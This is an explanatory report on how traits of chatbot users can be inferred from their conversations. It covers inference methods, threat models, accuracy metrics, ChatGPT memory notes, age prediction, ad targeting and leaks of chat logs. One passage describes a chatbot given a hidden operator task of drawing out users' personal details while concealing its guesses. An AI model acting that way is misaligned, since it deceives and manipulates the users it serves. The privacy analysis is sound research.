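# Inferring Traits of Chatbot Users from Their Conversations: Adversaries, Dataset Size and What a Measured Accuracy Proves

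## What it means to infer a trait from chatbot conversations

Attribute inference means guessing a person's trait from data in which the person did not state it. The trait may be simple, such as age, sex or country of residence, or harder to pin down, such as political leaning or personality. Researchers have made such guesses from Facebook likes, app ratings and lists of online friends for more than a decade. Chatbot histories are a newer and arguably richer source, since a regular user may spend years typing to the same service about work, health, family and money. Many published measurements of how well the guesses work rest on a few hundred to about a thousand volunteers, while the largest chatbot companies hold the conversations of many millions of people. Whether these companies can infer traits more accurately than the published studies depends on what they have more of and on what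 the published accuracies measure.

An invented user asks a chatbot on Monday how to fill in the dependants page of a form for extending a British work visa. On Wednesday they paste in a primary-school timetable and ask for a weekly plan that gets a child to swimming lessons and leaves time to reach a shift starting at two. On Friday they write that they hurt their lower back lifting a patient at work, and ask which stretches are safe.

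The user has stated the back injury and how it happened, so nobody needs to infer either. They have strongly implied, but not stated, that they live in Britain without British citizenship, have a child of primary-school age and work in nursing or care. Other traits have only become more likely, and a guess about any of them could easily be wrong. The user is probably a woman, because most people in that line of work are. They are probably between 25 and 50, and they may be short of money.

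The difference between implied and merely likelier is one of degree, and some systems put numbers on it. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a language model to list a user's attributes with a confidence for each: 0.9 or more for what the user stated or made very clear, 0.6 to 0.89 for what they clearly implied, 0.3 to 0.59 for weak implications, and 0.1 to 0.29 for speculation. (These are instructions to a model. A guess marked 0.8 need not turn out right eight times in ten.)

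Deleting Friday's message would remove the stated injury but leave most of the rest. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) ran roughly this test on the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers. They removed the messages that a filter flagged as explicit statements about age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then had a language model guess age bracket, gender and country from the remaining messages.

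Attribute inference is often grouped with two other privacy problems. One is extracting memorised training data, which means getting a model to reproduce text from its training set, so it can expose only people whose words are in that set. The other is identifying the author of an anonymous text, whereas attribute inference can succeed without revealing who the person is. In *Position*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) describe the model as a data store in memorisation and as an inference engine in attribute inference. Of 1,322 privacy papers from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, they counted 48.4% on leakage of training data and 5.8% on attribute inference.

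The term also has an older meaning, which can confuse readers of the literature. In that sense, the adversary already knows most of a person's record, has access to a model trained on that record, and uses the model to fill in a missing field. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, showed that the earlier attacks of this kind learned nothing from the model that ordinary statistical gap-filling could not supply without it. That result is reassuring about trained models, but it doesn't reduce the threat to the user with the visa form, which consists entirely of statistical gap-filling. People who write such messages tend to have certain traits, so an adversary can guess this user's traits whether or not the user's words were ever used to train a model.

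### Two ways to make the guess

The older method trains a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. It needs labelled users, meaning people whose conversations and true trait the attacker knows. Jia and Gong (2019) point out in *Defending against Machine Learning based Inference Attacks via Adversarial Examples* that an attacker can find such users because some people freely disclose a trait that others hide. The attacker turns each labelled user's text into numbers, either by counting words or by taking a language model's internal representation of the text. A training procedure then adjusts the classifier until its outputs match the known traits as well as possible. A careful attacker tests the classifier on labelled users held back from training, since it can learn quirks specific to the people it was trained on. The attacker then runs it on the target, the user whose trait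 they want to infer.

In *You Don't Know My Favorite Color*, Li, Song and Fan (2022) trained a two-layer neural network on a small chatbot's internal representations of single utterances. For each utterance, the network chose among 4,332 statements that might be true of the speaker. It chose correctly 37.59% of the time, against 0.72% for always naming the most common statement. Part of that gap comes from recognising what speakers had said outright. In the paper's example, one of the successes is inferring that a speaker is a vegan from an utterance in which the speaker says so.

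The newer method requires no training by the attacker. The attacker inserts the target's text into a fixed set of instructions and sends the result to a general-purpose language model, which returns the guesses. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, write this as $\hat{y} = M(P(t))$, where $t$ is the target's text, $P$ adds the instructions, $M$ is the model and $\hat{y}$ is the list of guessed traits. The attacker chooses only the model and the wording of the instructions, and the best choice is the one that yields the most correct guesses over all users and traits.

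Zero-shot inference means asking a model for a trait without giving it labelled users to learn from. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), whose tests on Reddit profiles brought the method to wide notice, illustrates it with a comment about getting stuck at a junction while waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre, because it had already learned the association from its training text. Researchers still need people whose traits they know to measure how often such guesses are right, but an attacker can make the guesses without them.

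Both methods can run on existing text. A party that controls the chatbot can also steer the conversation to get users to reveal more. Staab and colleagues describe an operator who gives the model a public task, such as travel advice, and a hidden task of drawing out personal details. After each message, the model records its guesses where the user cannot see them, then writes a friendly reply meant to elicit the missing details. The researchers showed in simulated conversations that the models of 2023 could already do this.

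### What a threat model specifies

Whether someone could work out your age from your chats depends on who is trying. Security researchers describe that party in a threat model, which states what the adversary wants, what it can see and what resources it has. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, classifies attacks on AI systems partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and access, and knowledge. An adversary is any party that makes such guesses against the user's wishes or without their knowledge, whether or not this is a crime. *You are Who You Know and How You Behave* (Gong and Liu, 2016) lists cyber criminals, social network providers, advertisers, data brokers and surveillance agencies.

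For guesses about chatbot users, a threat model has to settle six things:

- **Goal.** An advertiser looking for parents can put up with many wrong guesses. A fraudster who wants to frighten one particular person about their visa has to be right about that person.
- **Access to text.** Friday's message alone supports fewer guesses than the full week, and the full week fewer than three years.
- **Labelled users.** The adversary may have none, a few hundred volunteers, or millions of customers who once entered a date of birth.
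- **Computing power.** This limits how large a model the adversary can run, and over how many messages.
- **Outside data.** A billing address can settle the question of country before anyone reads a word of conversation.
- **Number of targets.** The adversary may want one person or a whole population, and may or may not be free to skip the hard cases.

An attack can have a much higher success rate under a threat model that lets the attacker skip users. Gong and Liu inferred the cities where people had lived from their online friends and app reviews, in a dataset of 1.1 million users. They were right for 57% of users. When the attacker used the same method and data but targeted only the half of users about whom it was most confident, the success rate rose above 90%.

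### Three meanings of "dataset size"

A company with millions of users has more data than a university with 668 volunteers. But "dataset size" can mean the number of labelled users, the amount of text per target, or the number of targets, and each has a different effect.

More labelled users help an attacker learn which cues go with which traits. Jayaraman and Evans illustrated this with tabular records rather than conversations. They had a gap-filling model pick the 100 people it rated most likely to be Hispanic in a set of Texas records. With 50 records to learn from, about 24 of the 100 picks were right; with 500, about 39; with 5,000, about 62. Zero-shot inference gets no such benefit because it doesn't learn from labelled users.

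More text from one person gives the attacker more cues, and how much that helps depends on the trait. Zaman and Garimella fed their model growing portions of each history and noted when its answer became correct and stayed correct. The median portion needed was 5% for gender and country, the smallest they tried, and 70% for age bracket.

Targeting more users does not make any individual guess more accurate, but it affects more people and lets an adversary with a mediocre method make many correct guesses in total.

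The number of users can mean different things in different studies, and these are easy to confuse when comparing them. *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey, 2026) used labels from 668 ChatGPT users to train classifiers, so more users might well have produced better classifiers. Zaman and Garimella tested a language model on 1,057 users without training it on them. Ten times as many users would have made the measured score more precise without making the model any better at guessing. No number of labelled users can remove all error, because two people can write the same words and differ in the trait. The error that remains is called the Bayes error.

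### How researchers score the guesses

Scoring requires a ground truth, the value against which researchers check each guess. This is usually the user's own answer to a questionnaire, though Staab and colleagues had human readers label the Reddit profiles. Scoring also requires a baseline, the score of an attacker who ignores the conversation and, for instance, always guesses the most common value.

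Suppose that 20 of 100 users have chronic back pain. Accuracy is the share of guesses that are correct, so an attacker who guesses "no" for every user has an accuracy of 80% without learning anything about anyone. A second attacker reads the conversations and flags 15 users, 10 of them correctly. With 5 false alarms and 10 missed cases, its accuracy is 85%. That is only 5 points above the 80% baseline, but this attacker has found half of the users with chronic back pain.

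The F1 score brings that out. It combines precision, the share of flagged users who really have the trait, with recall, the share of users with the trait whom the attacker flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The second attacker has a precision of 10/15, or 0.67, and a recall of 10/20, or 0.50, which gives an F1 of 0.57. The attacker who always says "no" has an F1 of zero for back pain. When a trait has several values, researchers often compute a weighted F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each value, weighted by how many users have that value.

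The choice of measure can change how impressive a result looks. Zaman and Garimella report a weighted F1 of 0.76 for gender, against 0.52 for always guessing "male", a gap of 24 points. The gap in accuracy is only about 10 points. Always guessing "male" is right 66% of the time, because 697 of their 1,057 users were men, and the recall figures they give for men and women imply that the model's accuracy was about 76%. Both gaps are valid, but the F1 gap is larger because weighted F1 heavily penalises the baseline for never identifying any women.

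For traits scored on a scale, researchers use the correlation between the guesses and the true scores, written *r*. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the guesses have no linear relation to the truth. If five users have true scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the attacker guesses 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5, the correlation is 0.8. A high correlation means that the guesses put people in roughly the right order with roughly the right spacing. A constant error doesn't affect it, so adding a full point to every guess would leave it at 0.8. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in the true scores that a straight-line prediction from the guesses accounts for, which is 64% here but only 4% when *r* is 0.2.

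### The Big Five

Most of the personality studies use the Big Five, which describes personality on five scales: openness to new ideas and experiences, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. (Some researchers reverse the last scale and call it emotional stability.) Everyone has a position on all five, and most people are near the middle of each.

The positions come from questionnaires in which people rate how well short statements describe them. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, used the BFI-10, which has ten statements, two per trait. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) used the IPIP-50, which has ten per trait. The shorter form is easier for volunteers but gives less precise scores. These scores serve as the ground truth, so their imprecision lowers the attacker's measured accuracy. Even someone who knew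 the user's character perfectly would not match them exactly.

Correlations in this area tend to be well below the 0.8 of the toy example. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024) compared ChatGPT's guesses with users' questionnaire scores and found average correlations between 0.126 and 0.438, depending on the set-up. The highest came when the researchers instructed the chatbot to draw out the user's personality.

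Other studies divide each scale into low, middle and high and report accuracy, so the baseline depends on where they cut. Desmarais (2026) reports accuracy of up to 60% in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, a Euronews article on the study of 668 ChatGPT users. That would be nearly twice the baseline if each group held a third of users, but if the middle group held 60% of them, an attacker could do equally well by guessing "middle" for everyone. Cögendez and colleagues do compare their results with a baseline, and their abstract reports a 44% gain for extraversion in conversations about relationships and personal reflection. That gain is relative, so on a baseline of one third it would mean an accuracy of 48%, not the 77% that a gain of 44 percentage points would give.

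## What providers and advertisers can see and already infer

The company that runs a chatbot holds every message about the visa form, the school timetable and the injured back. An advertiser whose ad appears under one of the answers doesn't see those messages, but can still target people like this user and may learn something about those who respond. Most of the public evidence on both parties is about ChatGPT. In October 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that more than 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week and that over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns there in about eight months.

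### What a provider holds that researchers lack

A researcher who wants real conversations usually has to ask users for them. A volunteer's export from ChatGPT contains the messages and answers, when each was sent, which model answered, and any ratings the user gave. OpenAI has the same records for everyone, including people who would never volunteer. It also knows when each account was opened, roughly where it connects from and, for subscribers, how they pay. Because OpenAI runs the model, it could also train a classifier on the model's internal representations of a conversation, which outsiders cannot read.

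A provider's biggest advantage may be its access to labels. Some users give a date of birth when they open an account, and others mention in passing that they are nurses, or diabetic, or Dutch. A provider could search its logs for such statements and label the users who made them. This would produce many labels, but some would be wrong, because some teenagers lie about their age. The labelled users might also be unrepresentative, since people who talk openly about an illness may write differently from people who keep it to themselves.

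Advertising gives providers facts from outside the chatbot. Many advertisers put OpenAI's measurement pixel, a small piece of code, on their websites to record what visitors do after clicking an ad. *OpenAI drops 25,000 user floor for ChatGPT ad exclusion audiences*, a trade-press article from PPC Land, reports that since 17 August 2026 existing pixels have also, by default, collected customer details from website forms and sent them to OpenAI in hashed form. Hashing turns an email address into a fixed string of characters. The string is hard to turn back into the address, but the same address always produces the same string, so two companies can find the customers they share. OpenAI offers this as a way to credit sales to ads, but a provider can also use it to connect some accounts to purchases that their owners never discussed with the chatbot.

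Companies could infer traits from all of this data, but they can also hold it for years without making a particular inference. Two features of ChatGPT give a better idea of what OpenAI's systems actually infer about users.

### The notes ChatGPT keeps

ChatGPT's memory feature saves short notes about a user and draws on them in later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) studied these notes using data that 80 users had requested under the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, and donated. Each user had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. ChatGPT saves each note by calling an internal tool, which leaves a trace in the exported data, so the researchers could recover the note and the message that prompted it. They found 2,050 notes for 65 of the 80 users, an average of about 32 each.

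The researchers searched the messages that led to the notes for words such as "remember", "save" and "note that", and found an explicit request behind only 84 notes. ChatGPT created the other 96% without being asked. That share is probably a little lower in reality, because a word search misses requests phrased another way, but most of the notes would still be unrequested unless the search missed a great many.

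The researchers gave GPT-4o the legal definitions and had it label every note. It labeled 28% as containing personal data. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person. Read literally, that covers nearly every note tied to an account, so GPT-4o must have applied a narrower definition. It labeled 7% of the notes (151) as containing data in the law's specially protected categories, mostly health. Of the 65 people with notes, 35 had at least one such note.

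Under OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT should not save sensitive facts of this kind unless the user asks. Even if all 84 explicit requests had concerned sensitive facts, 67 of the 151 notes would still have been saved without a request. The count of 151 is uncertain, though. When two of the researchers labelled 100 notes by hand, their labels matched GPT-4o's only 74% of the time on average, and a modest error rate can badly distort the count of a category that makes up only one note in fourteen.

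The most quoted result is that 52% of the notes contain psychological information. One note in the study records a user's fear of failure, particularly about major career decisions, but most are probably less intimate. Dash and colleagues sorted the psychological notes using a scheme with seven kinds of mental state, and 73% recorded a desire, compared with 14% for emotions and 11% for beliefs. Desires can range from wanting a promotion to wanting shorter answers. The labels are more reliable here, since human and model labels matched 93% of the time.

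The study is weaker evidence of inference than these figures suggest, because 84% of the notes were directly grounded in what the user had written. But the notes do make it easier to guess what sort of person a user is. Someone can read 32 sentences instead of three years of conversation, and those sentences leave out most of the recipes and spreadsheet formulas. In the conversations where ChatGPT saved anything, only about one message in eleven triggered a note. The researchers trained openly available models to imitate the note-taking and concluded that applying it to every message would have exposed additional sensitive information.

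The feature has changed since these people exported their data. ChatGPT can now also refer to past conversations directly, so a user who reads the saved notes no longer sees everything the system can use.

### Age prediction

Since January 2026, OpenAI has been guessing which ChatGPT users are under 18. It does this across its consumer accounts, and its guess sometimes contradicts the age a user has stated. This is by far the largest publicly documented case of attribute inference from chatbot use.

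OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists four kinds of signal: how long the account has existed, the hours when its owner is usually active, patterns of use over time, and stated age. A later help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a person talks about. OpenAI has not published the weight of each signal. An account that is inactive during school hours and used for quadratic equations in the evening might belong to a pupil, a maths teacher, or a parent whose child borrows the laptop, so even the best possible classifier would make some errors from these signals alone (the Bayes error).

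OpenAI automatically moves an account into ChatGPT for Teens if its system classifies the user as under 18, even if the user gave an adult date of birth. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) describes the launch of this version in August. In this version, the chatbot must not use romantic language or imply that it has feelings, and teenagers and parents can set hours when it is unavailable. OpenAI also restricts some sensitive content and shows no ads.

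On its pages about the system, OpenAI calls it imperfect but gives no error rate. The technology news site The Decoder, summarising a *Wall Street Journal* report of March 2026, wrote that the system had misclassified roughly 12% of minors as adults. With about 100 million under-18s using ChatGPT each week, that would be about 12 million people.

The 12% is hard to judge because the number of adults the system mistakes for minors is not given. Suppose 100 million of 1.2 billion users are minors. Always guessing "adult" would then be right for 92% of users. If a system catches 88% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults (the 5% is invented), its accuracy is about 94%, barely above that baseline. It flags 88 million minors and 55 million adults, so almost four in ten of the people it puts in the teenage version are adults.

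OpenAI can also reduce one error by increasing the other. When it is unsure of someone's age, it defaults to the more protective version, which lets fewer minors through but wrongly restricts more adults. So the 12% could fall without the system getting any better at telling minors from adults.

An adult mistakenly placed in ChatGPT's under-18 version gets an email and a prompt to verify their age through an outside company, Persona, which may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both. Persona deletes the selfie and ID within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported annoyance among adults who had to hand over more personal details to correct the mistake. Where verification is available, OpenAI also offers it to people who don't want their age predicted at all, so avoiding the prediction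 also means giving more reliable evidence of age.

Corrections also come mostly from adults mistaken for minors, who lose features and so have a reason to complain and verify their age. A fifteen-year-old who passes for an adult has good reason to keep quiet. If OpenAI learns from corrections, it therefore learns mostly about misclassified adults.

OpenAI's system missed one minor in eight, even though the company has enormous numbers of users who have stated their ages. This suggests that scale alone doesn't make such guesses close to perfect. But it is poor evidence of the most a provider could achieve, because OpenAI describes a system that works from general topics and habits of use, with a threshold set to suit a product. A party that cared only about accuracy could have a language model read each history closely, as Zaman and Garimella did with their volunteers' logs.

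### How a conversation selects an ad

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. They appear below answers for adults on the free plan and on Go, a paid plan. According to OpenAI's help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, if a user has turned personalisation off, the system chooses ads using the current conversation and basic context such as general location and language. If personalisation is on, it can also use past chats, saved memories and the user's earlier reactions to ads.

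When OpenAI launched ads in the European Economic Area and Switzerland in August 2026, it did not personalise them by default. According to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, it chooses ads using only the current topic, the user's general location and their device type, unless the user accepts a prompt to let it use more data.

Ad selection involves inference even with personalisation off. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a dedicated language model infers what the user wants from several turns of conversation. Southern (2026) explains in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* that OpenAI's system then generates its own queries and matches ads to them. For the invented user's Wednesday message, such a query might be "children's swimming lessons,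 weekday afternoons". This query names no trait, but it suggests that the user has a child.

OpenAI has to make more delicate guesses about users to decide where ads may not appear. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) rules out ads in conversations about a sensitive health condition of the user, a relative or a close friend, and in conversations about grief, loneliness, relationship distress, unstable housing, urgent legal jeopardy or serious financial hardship. To follow this rule, OpenAI's systems have to recognise that a user is lonely or in debt, and they also have to check conversations that turn out to involve none of these topics. Friday's message about the hurt back would probably need such a check. An outsider can't easily find out whether OpenAI keeps the result.

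Like OpenAI, Meta has linked conversations to advertising. It announced in October 2025 that it would begin using people's exchanges with its Meta AI assistant to choose the posts and ads they see.

### Choosing an audience without seeing a log

An advertiser can target a group of ChatGPT users in two main ways, neither of which lets it read their conversations. It can write context hints, which describe conversations where its product might be relevant, or upload a list of people it already knows, identified by email address, phone number or Android advertising ID.

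If a shop uploads the addresses of 200,000 customers who bought school uniforms, and OpenAI finds ChatGPT accounts for 40,000 of them, the shop can direct ads to those 40,000. It learns nothing new about them, since it already knew that they bought uniforms and very likely have children. OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* says that advertisers cannot see individual matches or pick people out of an audience, so the shop doesn't find out which customers were matched.

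An advertiser can target an uploaded list only if it matches at least 25,000 accounts. Without this minimum, a stalker could upload one person's email address, run an ad for debt advice, and infer that any reported click came from that person. Because only matched accounts count, the stalker can't reach the minimum by adding 24,999 invented addresses. The minimum matters because it is easy to become an advertiser. *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the news site 404 Media bought test ads in October 2026 and found that "essentially a random person" could create an audience.

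OpenAI gives advertisers aggregate figures about their ads. The advertiser version of its *Ads in ChatGPT* lists views, clicks, spending, average costs and conversions, which are purchases or other results the advertiser wanted. OpenAI states that it never gives advertisers users' chats, memories, names, email addresses or precise locations.

### How repeated ads could reveal a trait

Some platforms tell advertisers more. On a social network, an advertiser may be able to see the name of each person who comments on its ad. Li (2026), in *Attribute Inference from Interactive Targeted Ads*, examined what an advertiser could work out from such names over many campaigns. The attack uses only the ordinary tools for buying ads:

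1. The advertiser picks a sensitive trait, such as financial stress, and a targeting condition that tends to go with it. The platform may forbid targeting the trait directly, but a permitted interest can serve as a stand-in.
2. The platform shows the ad to some of the people who meet the condition. The advertiser doesn't know who they are.
3. A few of them react or comment where the advertiser can see their names. Each name now goes into a file together with the condition behind that ad.
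4. The advertiser repeats this with other conditions and other ads, and builds up a history for everyone who has reacted.
5. From each history it estimates how likely the person is to have the trait.

Bayes' rule does the last step. If the reactions are independent once the trait is known, then

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \prod_{c} \frac{P(y_c \mid \text{trait})}{P(y_c \mid \text{no trait})}$$

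where $y_c$ is what the advertiser saw the person do in campaign $c$. Take a trait that 10% of people have, which gives odds of 1 to 9. Suppose that 3% of people with the trait visibly react to a certain kind of ad, and 1% of people without it. One reaction triples the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. A second brings it to 50%. Failing to react multiplies the odds by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98, so silence tells the advertiser next to nothing. An attacker of this sort can learn a fair amount about the few people who react often, and very little about everyone else.

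In Li's tests, the attack did only somewhat better than guessing. After 160 campaigns, the best methods reached an AUC of about 0.64, or about 0.65 when users interacted more. AUC is the chance that the attacker scores a randomly chosen person with the trait higher than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Li simulated all the users, using public data to make the mix of traits realistic. The rates at which people with and without a trait respond to each ad also came from the simulation, and they largely determine the result. The score would have been higher if simulated people with the trait had been five times as likely to react as those without it, and close to 0.5 if they had been hardly more likely. The 0.64 therefore shows that the mechanism can work under plausible assumptions, but not how well it would work on an actual platform.

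The same simulation gives some support to OpenAI's approach. When the platform released only totals, the advertiser had no named reactions to analyse, so the attack could not work. ChatGPT's reports also consist of totals, so this form of the attack does not apply to them.

Advertisers can still make inferences about individual users on their own websites, where OpenAI's reporting rules have no effect. They may add a tracking tag to the link in an ad, and the tag is still attached when the user arrives. If a physiotherapy chain wrote context hints about lifting injuries, it would know that a visitor had come from that campaign, and it would learn the visitor's name if they booked an appointment. The chain could then infer that this person had discussed lifting injuries, but the inference is weak because OpenAI treats hints as guidance and may show the ad in other conversations. It also requires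 the user to click the ad and then give their details.

### What users know, and how few opt out

In *Hoovered up as a data point*, Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues surveyed 211 people in Britain who used chatbots at least monthly. Only 7%, or about 15 people, had opted out of having their chats used to train models, although respondents worried that companies could infer things about them without their knowledge. Many also wrongly believed that deleting data or opting out could make a model unlearn what it had already learned. The researchers cite earlier interviews in which people thought ChatGPT worked like a search engine, a belief that makes it hard to see what might happen to a message after ChatGPT answers it.

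A larger survey found similar results. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, started from a representative sample of 3,270 British adults in the summer of 2024 and questioned 906 who used chatbots at least weekly. Most did not know that companies could train models on their chats, or that users could opt out. Half said they removed sensitive details before sending a message, but the remaining text still leaves plenty to infer from.

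These surveys predate ChatGPT's ads and age prediction, and awareness may have grown since. Their questions were also mainly about training, and the training setting is the wrong control for someone worried about being profiled. ChatGPT has one setting for using chats to improve its models, another for personalised ads, and a third for whether ads may draw on past chats and memory. Age prediction runs separately from all three. A user in the 7% has opted out of training, but OpenAI's systems may still estimate their age and choose ads from what they type.

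### Stated limits, and what outsiders can check

OpenAI places meaningful limits on advertisers. It does not share conversations with them, reports ad results only in aggregate, does not allow targeting of small audiences, bars political ads and shows no ads in temporary chats. It also has a commercial reason to keep most of these promises, since an advertiser who could obtain the conversations would no longer need to pay OpenAI to reach the people who wrote them. But the limits mostly govern what leaves the company and put few bounds on what OpenAI itself may infer about users.

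OpenAI also changes its rules quickly, so a limit it states now may be gone within months. When ChatGPT's ads started in February 2026, advertisers had no way to track purchases, and OpenAI added the pixel in May. According to OpenAI's July documentation, advertisers couldn't use any list with fewer than 25,000 matches, but by early September they could use smaller lists to exclude people from a campaign. PPC Land points out that this exception is fairly harmless, because excluding a few people doesn't single them out for an ad.

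Outsiders can test some of this. Europeans can demand their data, which let Dash and colleagues compare ChatGPT's notes with OpenAI's policy. They found sensitive facts that should not have been in the notes. Journalists can buy ads and see what information they get back. Users can check their settings for the topics used to choose their ads and the age group ChatGPT has assigned to them.

Researchers could use that last setting to study the system's errors without OpenAI's help. They could ask a few thousand people for their true age and the age group shown in their settings, leave out anyone who has verified with Persona, and estimate how often the system mistakes adults for minors. Estimating how often it mistakes minors for adults would be harder, because researchers would have to recruit teenagers with their parents' consent, and some of those teenagers would have to admit that their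 account treats them as adults.

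## How conversations reach outsiders

Advertisers on ChatGPT receive totals, but other outsiders have obtained the conversations themselves through public links, browser extensions, a badly secured app, lawsuits and research datasets. In December 2026, a bankrupt chatbot company was about to hand its users' chats to a new owner. Some of these routes provide much more text per person than others, and some also provide labels, such as dates of birth.

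### Publicly shared links

ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot let users share a conversation with a friend or colleague by turning it into a web page with its own address. Search engines indexed many of these pages and web archives copied them, so strangers could find them too. In August 2025, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues collected 102,627 such conversations for *Chatbot Confessions* and could analyse 100,342 of them.

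They removed the chatbots' answers, then used pattern-matching and a language model to look for personal details in what users had typed. They found at least one privacy issue in 8,131 conversations, or 8.1%. About three quarters of the issues were low-risk, typically a single detail that would not identify anyone by itself. They rated 247 issues critical, a class that includes passwords, access keys and the health records of identifiable people. Locations were the most common detail, at 39% of issues. The share of conversations with an issue was about 7% on ChatGPT, 10% on Gemini and 37% on Copilot. The overall figure mostly reflects ChatGPT because it supplied 87% of the conversations.

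Mollaeefar and colleagues call their count a lower bound because people choose what to share and presumably keep their most private chats to themselves. That is plausible for chatbot use in general, but the count could be too high for the shared conversations themselves. The software agreed with expert annotators 77.5% of the time, and if it wrongly flagged just 4% of the harmless conversations, it would produce nearly 4,000 false cases, almost half the total.

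The study also captures less than an attacker could infer, because it mainly counts details that users disclosed. The researchers left out categories for religion, political opinion and sexual orientation because people rarely state these directly, and judging whether the context reveals them is subjective. Attribute inference involves guessing such unstated traits, so some of the 92% of conversations with no recorded issue may still reveal a good deal.

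An outsider usually gets one conversation per person this way, and can connect two shared conversations from the same user only if a name or another identifying detail appears in both. But a single conversation can be long, and the study found privacy issues 2.5 times as often in conversations of more than 15,000 characters as in short ones. In the long conversations, 60% of the disclosures came in the last quarter. The links in the study no longer work, because the platforms changed their sharing features or took old pages down after public complaints, but this didn't delete the copies other people have made.

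### Browser extensions

A browser extension with permission to read web pages can also read a chatbot's page. In December 2025, the security company Koi reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a free extension with more than six million users on Chrome, had been copying its users' chatbot conversations since July. The extension collected prompts, answers and timestamps from ten AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Koi found the same code in seven other extensions from the same publisher, for a total of over eight million users. The data went to an affiliated data broker.

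An extension of this kind collects nearly everything a user types from the day they install it, though it probably misses older conversations the user never reopens. Unlike any single provider, it can record what the same person asks both ChatGPT and Gemini. A broker that also buys browsing histories could add the sites the person visited before and after each question.

The extension's privacy policy mentioned the collection, so users had nominally agreed to it. But few people read the privacy policy of a free VPN, and many users presumably installed this one to protect their privacy.

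### Breaches of chatbot apps

Many chatbot apps come from small companies that pay for access to the large providers' models and store the conversations themselves. Early in 2026, 404 Media reported that a common configuration mistake had exposed the database of one such app, Chat & Ask AI. A security researcher could access about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. The files held each user's complete chat history, with timestamps and the name they had given their chatbot.

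The database held 300 million messages from 25 million people, so a user's "complete history" averaged 12 messages. Most of these users had probably tried the app a few times and stopped, while a minority may have written thousands of messages. A thief with this database could infer a lot about the heaviest users but little about the typical one.

The researcher reported the mistake and the company fixed it. There is no public evidence that a criminal found the database first, although someone who copied it quietly would have left none. The case shows how much text one error can expose. It also shows that conversations can be exposed without a breach of the model provider, since the app used models from large companies whose systems nobody had broken into.

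### Court orders

Courts can compel a provider to hand over conversations, and the amount handed over per person depends heavily on the kind of case. The largest disclosure so far is in the copyright suits that news publishers and authors brought against OpenAI in New York. In November 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

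Those 20 million conversations are a random sample from tens of billions. Even if the pool held only 10 billion, OpenAI would hand over one conversation in 500, so a user with 500 conversations would on average contribute one. The plaintiffs want to know how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles, and a protective order bars them from using the logs for anything else. They are therefore unlikely to profile anyone, even though they hold more conversations than any academic study in this area has used.

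Criminal investigators can demand conversations with a warrant. In October 2025, Forbes reported on a warrant in which US Homeland Security investigators demanded a ChatGPT user's conversations, name, address and payment details. Such a warrant may give investigators a known person's whole chat history, but only for one target at a time.

Court cases can also preserve text that users thought they had deleted. For several months in 2025, the copyright litigation forced OpenAI to keep deleted conversations.

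### Research releases

Researchers also publish conversations, with the users' permission. The best-known release is WildChat, which contains about a million ChatGPT conversations. Its creators offered free, anonymous access to the chatbot in exchange for consent to publish. They removed names and similar identifiers before release, but researchers later found many personal details left in the text, as Mollaeefar and colleagues point out.

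WildChat's million conversations came from roughly 200,000 internet addresses, or about five each. The dataset replaces each address with a code, which lets anyone group conversations from the same address, and gives a country for each. An attacker can therefore download a large set of conversations labelled with one trait, country, without recruiting anyone. But free, anonymous access attracted an unusual group of users and a disproportionate amount of toxic conversation, so cues learned from WildChat may not work well on other users, such as someone planning swimming lessons.

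### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and set out to sell substantially everything it owned, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the company offered the private chats of more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. It also offered IP addresses, location-related metadata and internal risk scores for flagged users.

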